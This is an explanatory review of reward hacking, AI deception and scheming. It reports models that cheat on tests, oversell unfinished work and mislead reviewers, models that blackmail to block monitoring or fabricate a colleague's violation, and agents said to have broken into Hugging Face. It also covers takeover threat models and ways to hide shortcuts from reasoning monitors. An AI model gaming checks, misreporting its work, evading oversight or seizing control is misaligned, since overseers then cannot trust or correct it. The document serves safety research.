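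Other definitions do not refer to the system's own beliefs or intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, bases its definition on studies of animal signals and refers to outcomes that benefit the system. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds in roughly this sense, though it has no plan to do so. Such definitions are useful to someone deciding whether to trust a report, since a false report does the same damage whatever caused it. But "pursuit" and "benefit" are vague terms for a network that produces false reports only because training rewarded them.

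*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter approach, in which deception depends on intention. A system intends an outcome if that outcome gave it enough reason to choose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the system would still prefer its policy to the alternative if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

The example is a game between a defender, who may be strong or weak, and an attacker, who cannot tell which. The defender can stand firm or retreat. Because defenders are rarely weak, the attacker does best to attack only those who retreat, so every defender does best to stand firm, which is a bluff if the defender is weak. If the attacker were guaranteed not to attack, the defender would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak. Preventing an attack is therefore the defender's reason for bluffing, which makes it an outcome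 the defender intends.

The same test applies to the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, which told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Suppose the assistant learns that the user will rate it well whatever it writes. If it then reports the error, the rating was probably its reason for hiding the error before, and it is reasonable to call the original message deceptive in the strict sense. If it understands the guarantee and still announces a successful booking, the rating can't have been its reason, although the message is just as false and the user still has no flight.

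## Can training for approval produce a system that aims at approval?

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and aiming at a high score is one way to produce such behaviour. A network could acquire that aim in at least three ways. Habits that scored well in particular tasks could grow into a general tendency to seek high scores. The network could develop an internal way of rating possible outputs and search for whichever rates highest. Or it could learn how its training works and choose its actions for the score they will receive.

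### Habits that grow into a tendency

A coding model might score better when it adds a checklist to its reports, leaves a failed step out of a summary, or writes special cases for known tests. Each of these may begin as a separate habit. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so if some part of the network responds to whatever would look finished in the current situation, training on all of these tasks strengthens that part.

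Suppose that there are 20 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Every time a shortcut pays off, training adds 1 unit of strength to that particular habit and 0.2 units to a shared tendency to look for shortcuts. After 200 such updates, spread evenly, each habit has a strength of 10 and the shared tendency has a strength of 40. In a new kind of task none of the habits applies, but the tendency does. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio.)

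The AI researcher Alex Turner doubts that training usually produces systems that want reward. In 2022 he accepted that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen a system's thinking about reward, but he added that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves.

The apparent-success-seeking that Ryan Greenblatt describes in coding models looks like a tendency of this kind. In his report for Redwood Research, he attributes it mainly to poor incentives in the grading of hard-to-check tasks. He also thinks it could broaden. If developers score work by how it looks months later, a model might learn to pursue success over longer periods, including by tampering that survives later checks.

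### What spreads from reward hacking

If habits can merge into something more general, a model that learns to cheat at one task should also behave differently on other tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained language models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, in which an assistant exploited the scoring rule for a short poem or a simple program. The models then cheated in new settings and tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

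Those models learned by imitating written examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead trained a model by reinforcement learning. They used coding tasks from the company's own training that the model could pass by cheating, and first made sure it knew about the possible cheats. Once the model had learned to use them, it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research.

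Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They made the tests for 103 coding problems wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code, and the prompt hinted at both methods. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end.

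The researchers then measured misbehaviour that had nothing to do with coding. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced. In another, it could fabricate a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead its employer to expand the use of AI. An automated auditor also tested 101 other scenarios. Misbehaviour rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

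Adding the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt prevented most of this. Models trained with this prompt still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour scores were very close to those of models that had not. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that it worked in their setting. But according to Jose and Stastny, a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

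Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, remained so in debates, and approved of the model's own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives so large a difference.

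The researchers conclude that their documents could form a new association but not override an old one, in this case the link between cheating and general bad character that pretraining had presumably created. The evidence for a new association came from another set of about 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models that read these and then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, an effect that learning to cheat did not have on its own.

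That explanation fits a broader account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that training after pretraining brings out and refines one of the many characters a language model can play, the assistant. On this account, an update that rewards cheating favours the characters who would cheat in that situation. When nobody has permitted cheating, those tend to be dishonest characters, who are also more likely to blackmail an engineer. If the prompt permits it, an obedient character would cheat too.

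In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that shortcuts teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that this strategy carries over to new situations. But a model with an inoculation prompt learns to game its evaluator just as thoroughly without becoming broadly misaligned. Learning to game an evaluator may therefore contribute to broad misalignment, but it is not enough to cause it.

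For the same reason, these experiments are only indirect evidence about approval. They show that rewarding a narrow behaviour can change how a model behaves in many situations. But blackmail does not help a program pass its tests, so most of the behaviour that spread was not aimed at scoring well. The preference for less knowledgeable graders in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues is closer to such an aim.

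Jose and Stastny used a single model and a single set of tasks in which only cheating could succeed, and another language model judged much of the misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, this kind of misalignment can remain but appear only when something in the context triggers it. A model may therefore behave well in the usual tests and badly when the context resembles its training.

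### A search for what a judge rates highest

A system trained for approval may learn to predict approval. If the network or a program around it makes such predictions, the system can draft several plans, score each by its predicted approval and carry out the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n selection with the scoring done inside the system. However, a planner can do more damage than random sampling because it can design a plan around an error in the scoring instead of finding such a plan by chance.

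Turner warned in 2022 against designing AI systems to aim at high evaluations. Suppose developers want diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they succeed in making the actor care only about the grader's estimate. If some plan would lead the grader to predict a billion diamonds while producing none, the actor will look for that plan, because it has perfectly learned its goal of getting a high estimate.

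He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. As long as she judges well, they behave alike. If they discover something that fools her, such as leaving a textbook open on the desk, the second child has a reason to do it and the first does not. The first child can still make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he isn't searching for mistakes.

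Turner does not object to comparing plans. A person who thinks of three ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that feels best is judging plans, but is not searching for the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling. Some maximisers are not dangerous either. A grader that approves one exact plan and rejects all others cannot be fooled, but it is useless if the developers want plans they could not have written themselves. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could assess unfamiliar plans and withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

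One commenter replied that planning against a learned judge is sometimes unavoidable, because a system may have no examples to copy and too few chances to practise. They also doubted that such systems are necessarily hard to align, citing Go programs.

Go is a good test of this because its strongest programs combine learned evaluation with search. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any person, has a neural network that estimates who is winning in any position. The network learned to do this from millions of games KataGo played against itself. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations and uses the network's estimates to choose among them.

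In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go-playing program. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. Its main method was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the second program's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The method was simple enough for people to learn, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer during play.

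KataGo's position evaluations were excellent in the games it usually played but badly wrong in positions that an opponent could deliberately create. Searching further ahead made the attack harder but did not stop it.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024, a team that included several of the original researchers tested this defence, a different kind of network, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. These defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

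The comparison with Turner's actor is inexact. The attacking program corresponds to the actor, because it found KataGo's errors. KataGo was not looking for them, since an error would make it lose. The rules of Go also determine the winner regardless of what KataGo's network predicted, whereas a system that aims only at its judge's verdict has no such independent check. A plan that fools the judge succeeds by the system's standard, so the system gains nothing by correcting the judge's mistake.

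None of this shows that training for approval usually produces a system that aims at approval, though a model that compares possible answers in its written reasoning could come close.

### Acting to score well in training

A capable model might also work out how its scores come about. The best-known argument that it would is by Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, largely with human feedback. Magma keeps making Alex more powerful and takes only obvious safety measures. Cotra does not claim that real companies will act like this, but wants to know what would happen if they did. Her argument runs as follows:

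1. Training on many hard tasks makes Alex a creative planner that can handle new situations.
2. Alex comes to understand its own position. It learns that it is a machine-learning model, how people score it and which mistakes they make. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.
3. The evaluators make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.
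4. Training favours whatever earns the most reward. It therefore pushes Alex to "play the training game", which means acting as its evaluators would like while knowingly ignoring their intentions whenever that scores better.
5. After release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. Eventually the surest way to a high reward is to seize control of the process that gives it.

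Cotra thinks ordinary safety measures would change how Alex games its training but wouldn't stop it from doing so. If Magma hired more careful evaluators, Alex would have reason to look for mistakes that careful people make. If Magma punished a failed attempt to take control, training would select for waiting until an attempt was more likely to succeed.

There is strong evidence for the third premise, because people approve wrong answers in predictable ways. The second premise has become more plausible since 2022, because language models now write and grade a good deal of the code used to train other models. The fourth premise is harder to defend than either of these.

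Suppose that dishonesty earns one extra point in 2% of training situations. A perfectly honest model then scores 0.02 points below the maximum on average. A model that plays the training game gets the maximum, but so does a model that, without any theory of its own training, has learned to write what evaluators like in those kinds of situation and is honest in all others. If training finds the highest-scoring behaviour, it won't produce a completely honest model, but it could produce either of the other two. Cotra's case for the training game therefore depends on how capable Alex is, because a planner that understands its evaluators can find opportunities that no learned habit covers.

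Ajeya Cotra considered whether gradient descent might favour honesty because it is a simpler or more natural strategy. She thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to create Alex, her hypothetical AI model, would produce a strategy that consistently scored lower than another. Even if honesty and gaming scored equally well, the scores would give no reason to expect honesty.

### Reward as a cause rather than an aim

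In another essay from 2022, Turner argued that people such as Cotra had misunderstood what reward does. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a network never receives its reward as an input. The reward changes the weights, strengthening the computations that led to the action. In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they didn't produce the action.

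If the robot later learns that pressing the button would change its weights, that does not give it a reason to press the button. A robot that has come to care about clearing up rubbish would even have a reason not to, because the change might make it stop caring about rubbish.

Turner considers Cotra's argument that training favours whatever earns the most reward too weak. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he points out that evolution did not make reproductive success most people's main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that regularly comes with it. For example, when the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training, the training selected equally for reaching the coin and reaching the edge.

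Mathematical proofs show that some learning algorithms always find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these proofs assume an agent that tries everything. If people learned like that, they could not avoid becoming drug addicts, because they would eventually try every drug. A real agent that has never pressed its reward button has no experience that could strengthen the habit of pressing it.

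Turner expected capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but not to make it their main aim. He also restricted his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the essayist Gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. A system built to plan for the highest predicted reward clearly optimises it.

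Pretrained language models raise a more serious difficulty because they have been trained on a lot of text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning, whereas Turner's robot started with no thoughts about reward. If a model sometimes reasons about what a grader wants and then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning. In a note added in 2025, Turner said that he had not appreciated this when he wrote the essay. He wrote that RLHF might well reinforce such thoughts and that evidence now had to settle the question.

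Cotra's conclusion also does not depend entirely on reward being the motive. If Alex ended up with some other goal, as people did under evolution, she expects human control would still stand in its way. Even a model that wanted to help people would have had to play the training game to keep its score up, so its training record would look like that of a model with a different goal. But this argument requires the other goal to be ambitious enough to make control over people worth having, because a system with only a jumble of habits about rubbish and bins would have no obvious use for power.

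### Motives that earn the same score

The *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, brings the two positions into one framework. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning anything inside a network that drives its behaviour. To predict which patterns will control a released model, one looks for those that cause actions in training that lead to their own survival. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names three main candidates: schemers; fitness-seekers, which aim at the selection itself or something very close to it, such as reward; and kludges, which pursue a collection of things that led to reward in training, such as flattering the user.

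Turner's account predicts something like a kludge, while Cotra's reward-maximising Alex is a fitness-seeker. The best-adapted version of each would behave identically in training, so reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Predicting that requires other considerations, such as which pattern gradient descent finds more easily. The difference would matter after release, when a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward and a kludge probably would not.

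Mallen admits that the model leaves out a lot, including the effects of a system reflecting on its own motives, which might matter most. Selection in the ancestral environment explains only part of what people want today, and culture explains much of the rest. Memories and messages shared between AI systems could similarly shape what those systems want.

Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that current models' misbehaviour is still incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. METR's August 2026 report concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their scorer worked.

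Fitness-seekers would be less dangerous than schemers in some respects. Their aims are easy to satisfy, because a developer can give a high score with almost no effort. They have little reason to cooperate with one another, since a system that cares only about the reward for its current task would report another copy's misconduct if doing so increased that reward. They are also easier to notice, because a system that seeks immediate reward cannot wait years for a better opportunity.

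Fitness-seekers could still cause serious harm. Another AI system, or a person trying to seize power, could get their help by promising a high score. One copy might adopt a more ambitious goal during a long project and pass it on to other copies through shared notes. A powerful enough fitness-seeker might also take control just to secure its reward, however small. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such aims to hunger, which is not dangerous in itself but becomes so if the best way to satisfy it is to get round the people in charge.

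Developers' own choices could favour schemers. As Greenblatt notes, training that rewards cheating selects for models that cheat in training, while companies choose training methods whose models behave well with customers. A schemer would pass both tests, because it games its training to survive and behaves well elsewhere to avoid suspicion. A model that has learned to cheat only in settings that look like training would also pass, and Greenblatt accepts that schemers are not the only possibility.

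### Harm without a goal

Large-scale harm might not require any network to have a goal of its own. The first part of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a society that uses machine learning to pursue whatever it can measure. Persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true, and lowering the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can test a vast number of strategies, but only against a measure.

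Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, or 600. Extra patrols would prevent 50 crimes and reduce the reports to 570. A slow, confusing online form would cut the reporting rate to 50%, and criminals who felt safer would commit 20 more crimes, so there would be 510 reports of 1,020 crimes. A system that chooses the policy with the fewest reports will choose the form, even if neither the system nor the official who installed it intends to deceive anyone.

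People would notice many such failures and introduce better measures. Christiano worried that the new measures would have weaknesses too, and that systems would keep getting better at exploiting them. People would lose the ability to tell whether things were going well, and with it the ability to change course. He expected this to happen gradually, with no single moment when control passed from people to machines.

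The economist Robin Hanson objected that this is a familiar problem. People have long relied on lawyers, managers and officials who know more than they do and whose interests differ from theirs. Economists have studied these relationships, and Hanson saw little evidence in their work that the losses become catastrophic as the agents become more capable. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in 2020 and found little direct support for Christiano's scenario. They also found that the research rarely considers agents much more intelligent than the people they serve, so it is weak evidence for or against the scenario.

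People also rely on information other than these measures. Users' complaints about the flattering version of ChatGPT, for instance, outweighed their good ratings within days. Christiano's scenario would require systems to exploit measures faster than people could correct them, in most of the areas that matter. However, we can't infer much about faults that people do not notice from the quick correction of an obvious one.

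Mallen describes a narrower version of the problem, which he calls "Potemkin work" after the sham villages of Russian legend. Developers increasingly use AI systems to do AI research. Research that makes models more capable is fairly easy to check, because developers can test a new model on a good benchmark, but research on whether a model is safe is much harder to check. Systems that perform well only where someone might check could therefore speed up capability research much more than safety research, while producing safety research that looks convincing.

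Fitness-seeking would cause this, but Mallen notes that it could happen without any such motive. A model may lack the skills for work that is hard to check because its training gave it little useful feedback on that work. Careless work also slows capabilities research, and that delay could help if people used it to do the safety research themselves.

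## What brings seeming right closer to being right?

Developers can narrow the gap between seeming right and being right by obtaining more accurate verdicts, building a reward model that makes fewer mistakes, optimising less hard against that model, or changing what training rewards. Each method helps with some errors but not others.

### Checks that a program can run

A program that checks an answer against the correct one is unaffected by how confidently the answer is worded. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) compares this kind of check with a language model's judgement as a source of reward. In one version, a small model working on school mathematics problems was rewarded whenever its final answer matched the correct one. In the other, an evaluator was given the solution and asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to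 "Yes". The evaluator was the model being trained, so its weights changed during training too.

Both rewards raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%. But when the team kept training using the evaluator's verdicts as the reward, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. The team attributes this to the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever it was asked to confirm, as people do in surveys.

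Showing the evaluator, but not the policy, the correct answers to a few of the training prompts prevented most of this. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the prompts, and fell only slightly when it had them for 1%.

The logarithm may help to explain why so few were enough. As an invented example, suppose the evaluator gives a plain right answer a 95% chance of being correct and a wrong answer with the winning phrases 99%. On an ordinary prompt, the wrong answer's reward is 0.04 higher. If the evaluator has seen the correct answer, it gives the wrong one only 1%, so the wrong answer's reward is 4.55 lower. The phrases stop raising the average reward once the team checks about 0.9% of the prompts. This works only if the policy can't distinguish the checked prompts from the rest. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned to treat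 a recognisable 2% of users differently, and a policy could presumably learn to be accurate only where it recognises a check.

Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unexamined, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, as Wang and colleagues point out. The meta-evaluation team tested this by giving a model the correct answer with each question during training, then a randomly chosen answer afterwards. The model rewarded for matching the correct answer exactly relied heavily on the planted answer and tended to produce arguments for it. The team then trained another model with an evaluator that judged whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer. This model did not use the planted answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

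A stronger check can improve a model's work and still widen the gap between seeming right and being right. Suppose a programming job has 100 requirements, 60 of which have tests. A model starts out meeting 70% of both the tested and the untested requirements. After training, it meets all 60 tested requirements but only 20 of the other 40. It now meets 80 requirements in total instead of 70, but its test score has risen from 70% to 100%, and all the remaining faults are in the untested requirements.

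Models can also influence what the tests cover, because they often write the tests themselves. In his report for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes models that strongly tended to avoid testing a program from end to end. They did such testing badly even when he asked for it, and tended to use narrow tests that were very likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests had coincided with low rewards in training.

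### Reviewers, debates and better-equipped people

A second model can review work that no program can check. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he asked for a critical review and told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, the first model's write-up could mislead the reviewer. Reviewers caught cheating much more often when their instructions mentioned it and described the type to look for. When they reported it, they often seemed to understate how bad it was and overstate how much the model had achieved.

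Asking a model directly about problems in its work made a surprising difference. In one project, models built a set of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a nicely formatted sample without comment. It identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

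He tried several ways of getting models to finish what they had started. Telling them firmly to be thorough did little. A checklist with a separate reviewer worked better, but he had to make the model return to the top of the list after each round of fixes, because otherwise it skipped the remaining steps. A planning agent also helped by splitting the project into smaller tasks, reviewing the results and assigning any missing work.

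This arrangement mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it made the work slower and the results more bloated. With Claude Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on it. Greenblatt switched to a shorter one, with another model checking the work and a fresh copy doing whatever was missing. The reviewers were still somewhat easy to mislead, so the gap between seeming right and being right was smaller, but part of it now lay in the write-ups they read.

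Debate is meant to correct for one-sided write-ups. Two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on false answers being harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for flaws. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a passage they could not see, while two models that could see it argued for opposite answers. A tool confirmed which of the models' quotations were genuine. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

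Wen and colleagues had used questions from the same dataset, but with a single model arguing for its own answer, so there was no opposing model to point out the invented evidence. Debate is less helpful if both models share a false belief, or if explaining a flaw takes longer than the judge has. It is also harder to set up for a month of research work than for a question with two possible answers.

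People can also judge better with more time or better tools, such as the white lines that OpenAI added to the robot's scene. But 100,000 verdicts take 5,000 hours at three minutes each and 25,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. It may be better to spend the extra time only on a small random sample, since fifteen-minute verdicts on 1% of the cases would take 250 hours. The meta-evaluation result makes this look promising, but that experiment used known answers to mathematics problems, whereas a careful person can still be wrong.

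### Repairing the learned judge

If a reward model overvalues some feature, developers can add comparisons in which that feature appears in the worse answer. A method by He and colleagues automates this. It keeps the answer that people preferred, inserts the suspect feature into the rejected one with as few other changes as possible, and checks that the preferred answer is still better. It then retrains the reward model on these pairs.

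In the invented example from earlier, raters compared 100 pairs of right and wrong answers, and the best-fitting reward model gave 1.67 points for correctness and 1.27 for length. Suppose the developer adds 100 pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and the right one is always labelled better. The wrong answer is now longer in 120 pairs, and the right one is labelled better in 112 of them. The second equation becomes w_c − w_l = ln(112/8) = 2.64, while the first stays the same, so correctness is worth 2.79 points and length only 0.15.

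He and colleagues report that their retrained reward models resisted reward hacking better in tests and largely kept their general ability to judge answers. But a person or program first has to suspect the right feature and decide that it is unrelated to quality. For example, an evaluator who believes that long answers are better will not add these pairs.

Optimising the policy can help reveal the reward model's errors. Developers can collect outputs that earn undeserved high scores, label them correctly and retrain the reward model. This provides the fresh comparisons that Gao and colleagues expected to help most, but further optimisation may then find new errors, as KataGo's later opponents did. Wang and colleagues also warn that a policy and an evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

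An ensemble uses several judges because an output that fools one may not fool the others. The generator discussed earlier produces polished wrong answers that score 0.9 and right answers that score 0.8. If one judge in a panel of four gives the polished answers 0.3 and the other three give them 0.9, their average falls to 0.75. Right answers, still at 0.8, now rank first, and best-of-64 selection returns them almost every time. If all four judges give the polished answers 0.9, the average stays at 0.9 and selection fails as before. Penalising outputs that the judges disagree on wouldn't help either, because here they all agree.

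Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the judges and half independent. Averaging four judges' scores reduces the error variance to 0.625, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. The disagreement among the judges reflects only the half that isn't shared.

The meta-evaluation team averaged the verdicts of four language models from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way, because the policy found bad templates that most of the evaluators approved. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already reported that ensembles failed to prevent several real cases of reward hacking. It compares ensembles whose members share one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The distinction matters because many methods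 for estimating a reward model's uncertainty account only for the limited number of comparisons and miss errors that come from pretraining.

Ensembles that use less compute may be more prone to shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which a single shared network has several output layers, and another that averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions. Members that share a network have fewer opportunities to make different mistakes. An ensemble can expose an error only if at least one member learned from data, a base model or evidence that does not lead to that error.

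### Optimising less, and what it costs

If developers can't repair the judge, they can rely on it less. One way is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. But a developer who sees only the scores can't tell how strong to make the penalty, because the mean score keeps rising after the share of right answers has peaked.

Early stopping has the same problem. The meta-evaluation team could stop training before accuracy collapsed because it had separate problems with known answers. The team notes that stopping avoids the collapse but doesn't remove the evaluator's weakness, so anyone who later used the same evaluator to select among the model's outputs could run into it again.

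The distance a policy has moved is also an imperfect guide to the danger. Wahi points out that a policy can move far in a direction where the evaluator is accurate, or move only a little and still favour a fault that was common from the start. Limiting the number of words edited in a stored prompt doesn't limit the change in behaviour as a KL penalty does, because a single added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal and a long addition may hardly change it.

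Pessimistic methods lower the score of any output whose score is uncertain. One simple version uses the lowest score from an ensemble of judges, so the polished wrong answer above would get 0.3. This makes the policy less likely to explore outputs that only some judges score highly, including unusual good ones. It doesn't help when every judge gives a wrong answer a high score.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward R has a known correlation r with the proxy P on the starting policy's outputs. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever reward with that correlation gives it the lowest score.

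The worst case has a fairly simple formula. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting policy's outputs. Any true reward with correlation r can then be written as

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · Q

where Q is some pattern of scores that is uncorrelated with P and has the same mean and standard deviation. The proxy contains no information about Q, so Q may be lowest exactly where the new policy has moved. The worst possible average reward for the new policy is therefore

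r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²)

Here E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. To compute χ², the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one is squared and averaged over the starting policy's outputs, and 1 is subtracted from the result. Subtracting E[P]² removes the part of the movement that the proxy accounts for.

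For the generator with three kinds of answer, the correlation between the score and correctness is 0.86. The policy with the best worst case gives 91% right answers and 9% polished wrong ones. It drops plain wrong answers because they do badly under every reward that fits the assumption. It hardly changes the balance between right and polished wrong answers, because some of those rewards favour right answers and others favour polished wrong ones. A policy that maximised the score would give only polished wrong answers.

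Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic response and RLHF for a language model. They compared it with the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which trains on a single proxy and penalises distance from the starting policy.

| Setting | True gain, single proxy | True gain, worst-case training | Worst case, single proxy | Worst case, worst-case training |
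|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The gains are relative to the starting policy, in units that differ between settings. Worst-case training reduced the true gain by about 35% for the language model and about 25% in traffic control, but it turned a loss into a gain in the pandemic simulation. An ensemble, which the team tried only on the language model, achieved less than half the gain of worst-case training.

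The comparison somewhat favours the single-proxy method, because the researchers chose the strength of its penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do. For the language model, the true reward was itself only a larger model's score. The worst-case figures leave out situations that the starting policy never reached, where the reward could be arbitrarily bad.

Worst-case training has its own setting that is hard to choose, the correlation r. In the tomato simulation, the policy's true reward was 5.96 before training. Training with r between 0.2 and 0.6 raised it to between 6.65 and 8.24. The reward fell to about 1 or less when r was 0.1, which was too cautious, or 0.7 and above, which put too much trust in the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value of r.

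Giving up a third of the improvement in reward is not worthwhile for a writing assistant whose mistakes people can easily correct, but it may be worthwhile where a single bad outcome would be very harmful.

### Changing what training rewards

Inoculation prompting, which permits cheating during training, can limit the wider misbehaviour that cheating leads to. The model still learns to cheat, however, so the method does not directly improve the work being rewarded. Greenblatt writes that in practice neither this method nor character training, which rewards a model for behaving like a particular kind of assistant, has removed models' tendency to oversell unfinished work.

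A confession is a separate report that a model writes after its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write them. In a confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward.

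In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 80% of cases, it left about one violation in 18 unconfessed, but at 20% that share would be more than one in five.

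OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool, using the same judge to score both its answers and its confessions. As expected, the answers got worse while their scores rose. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge. If so, training that favours the easiest way to satisfy the judge can improve confessions even as it makes answers worse.

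Confessions reveal bad work but don't prevent it. They mostly failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake. When a model misses an error in its answer, its confession will miss the error too. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power. If developers started to penalise answers because of what the confessions revealed, they would remove the separation that lets a model confess without losing reward.

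A model's written reasoning can reveal shortcuts too, as long as training doesn't reward the model for making the reasoning look good. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the signs of a shortcut without stopping the model from taking it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps its automated graders from seeing the reasoning.

Developers can easily let graders see a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether it had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. Developers can still reward a clear explanation in the final answer, as the meta-evaluation team did for mathematics, but they need some reasoning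 that no reward has shaped.

### When the system may have a goal of its own

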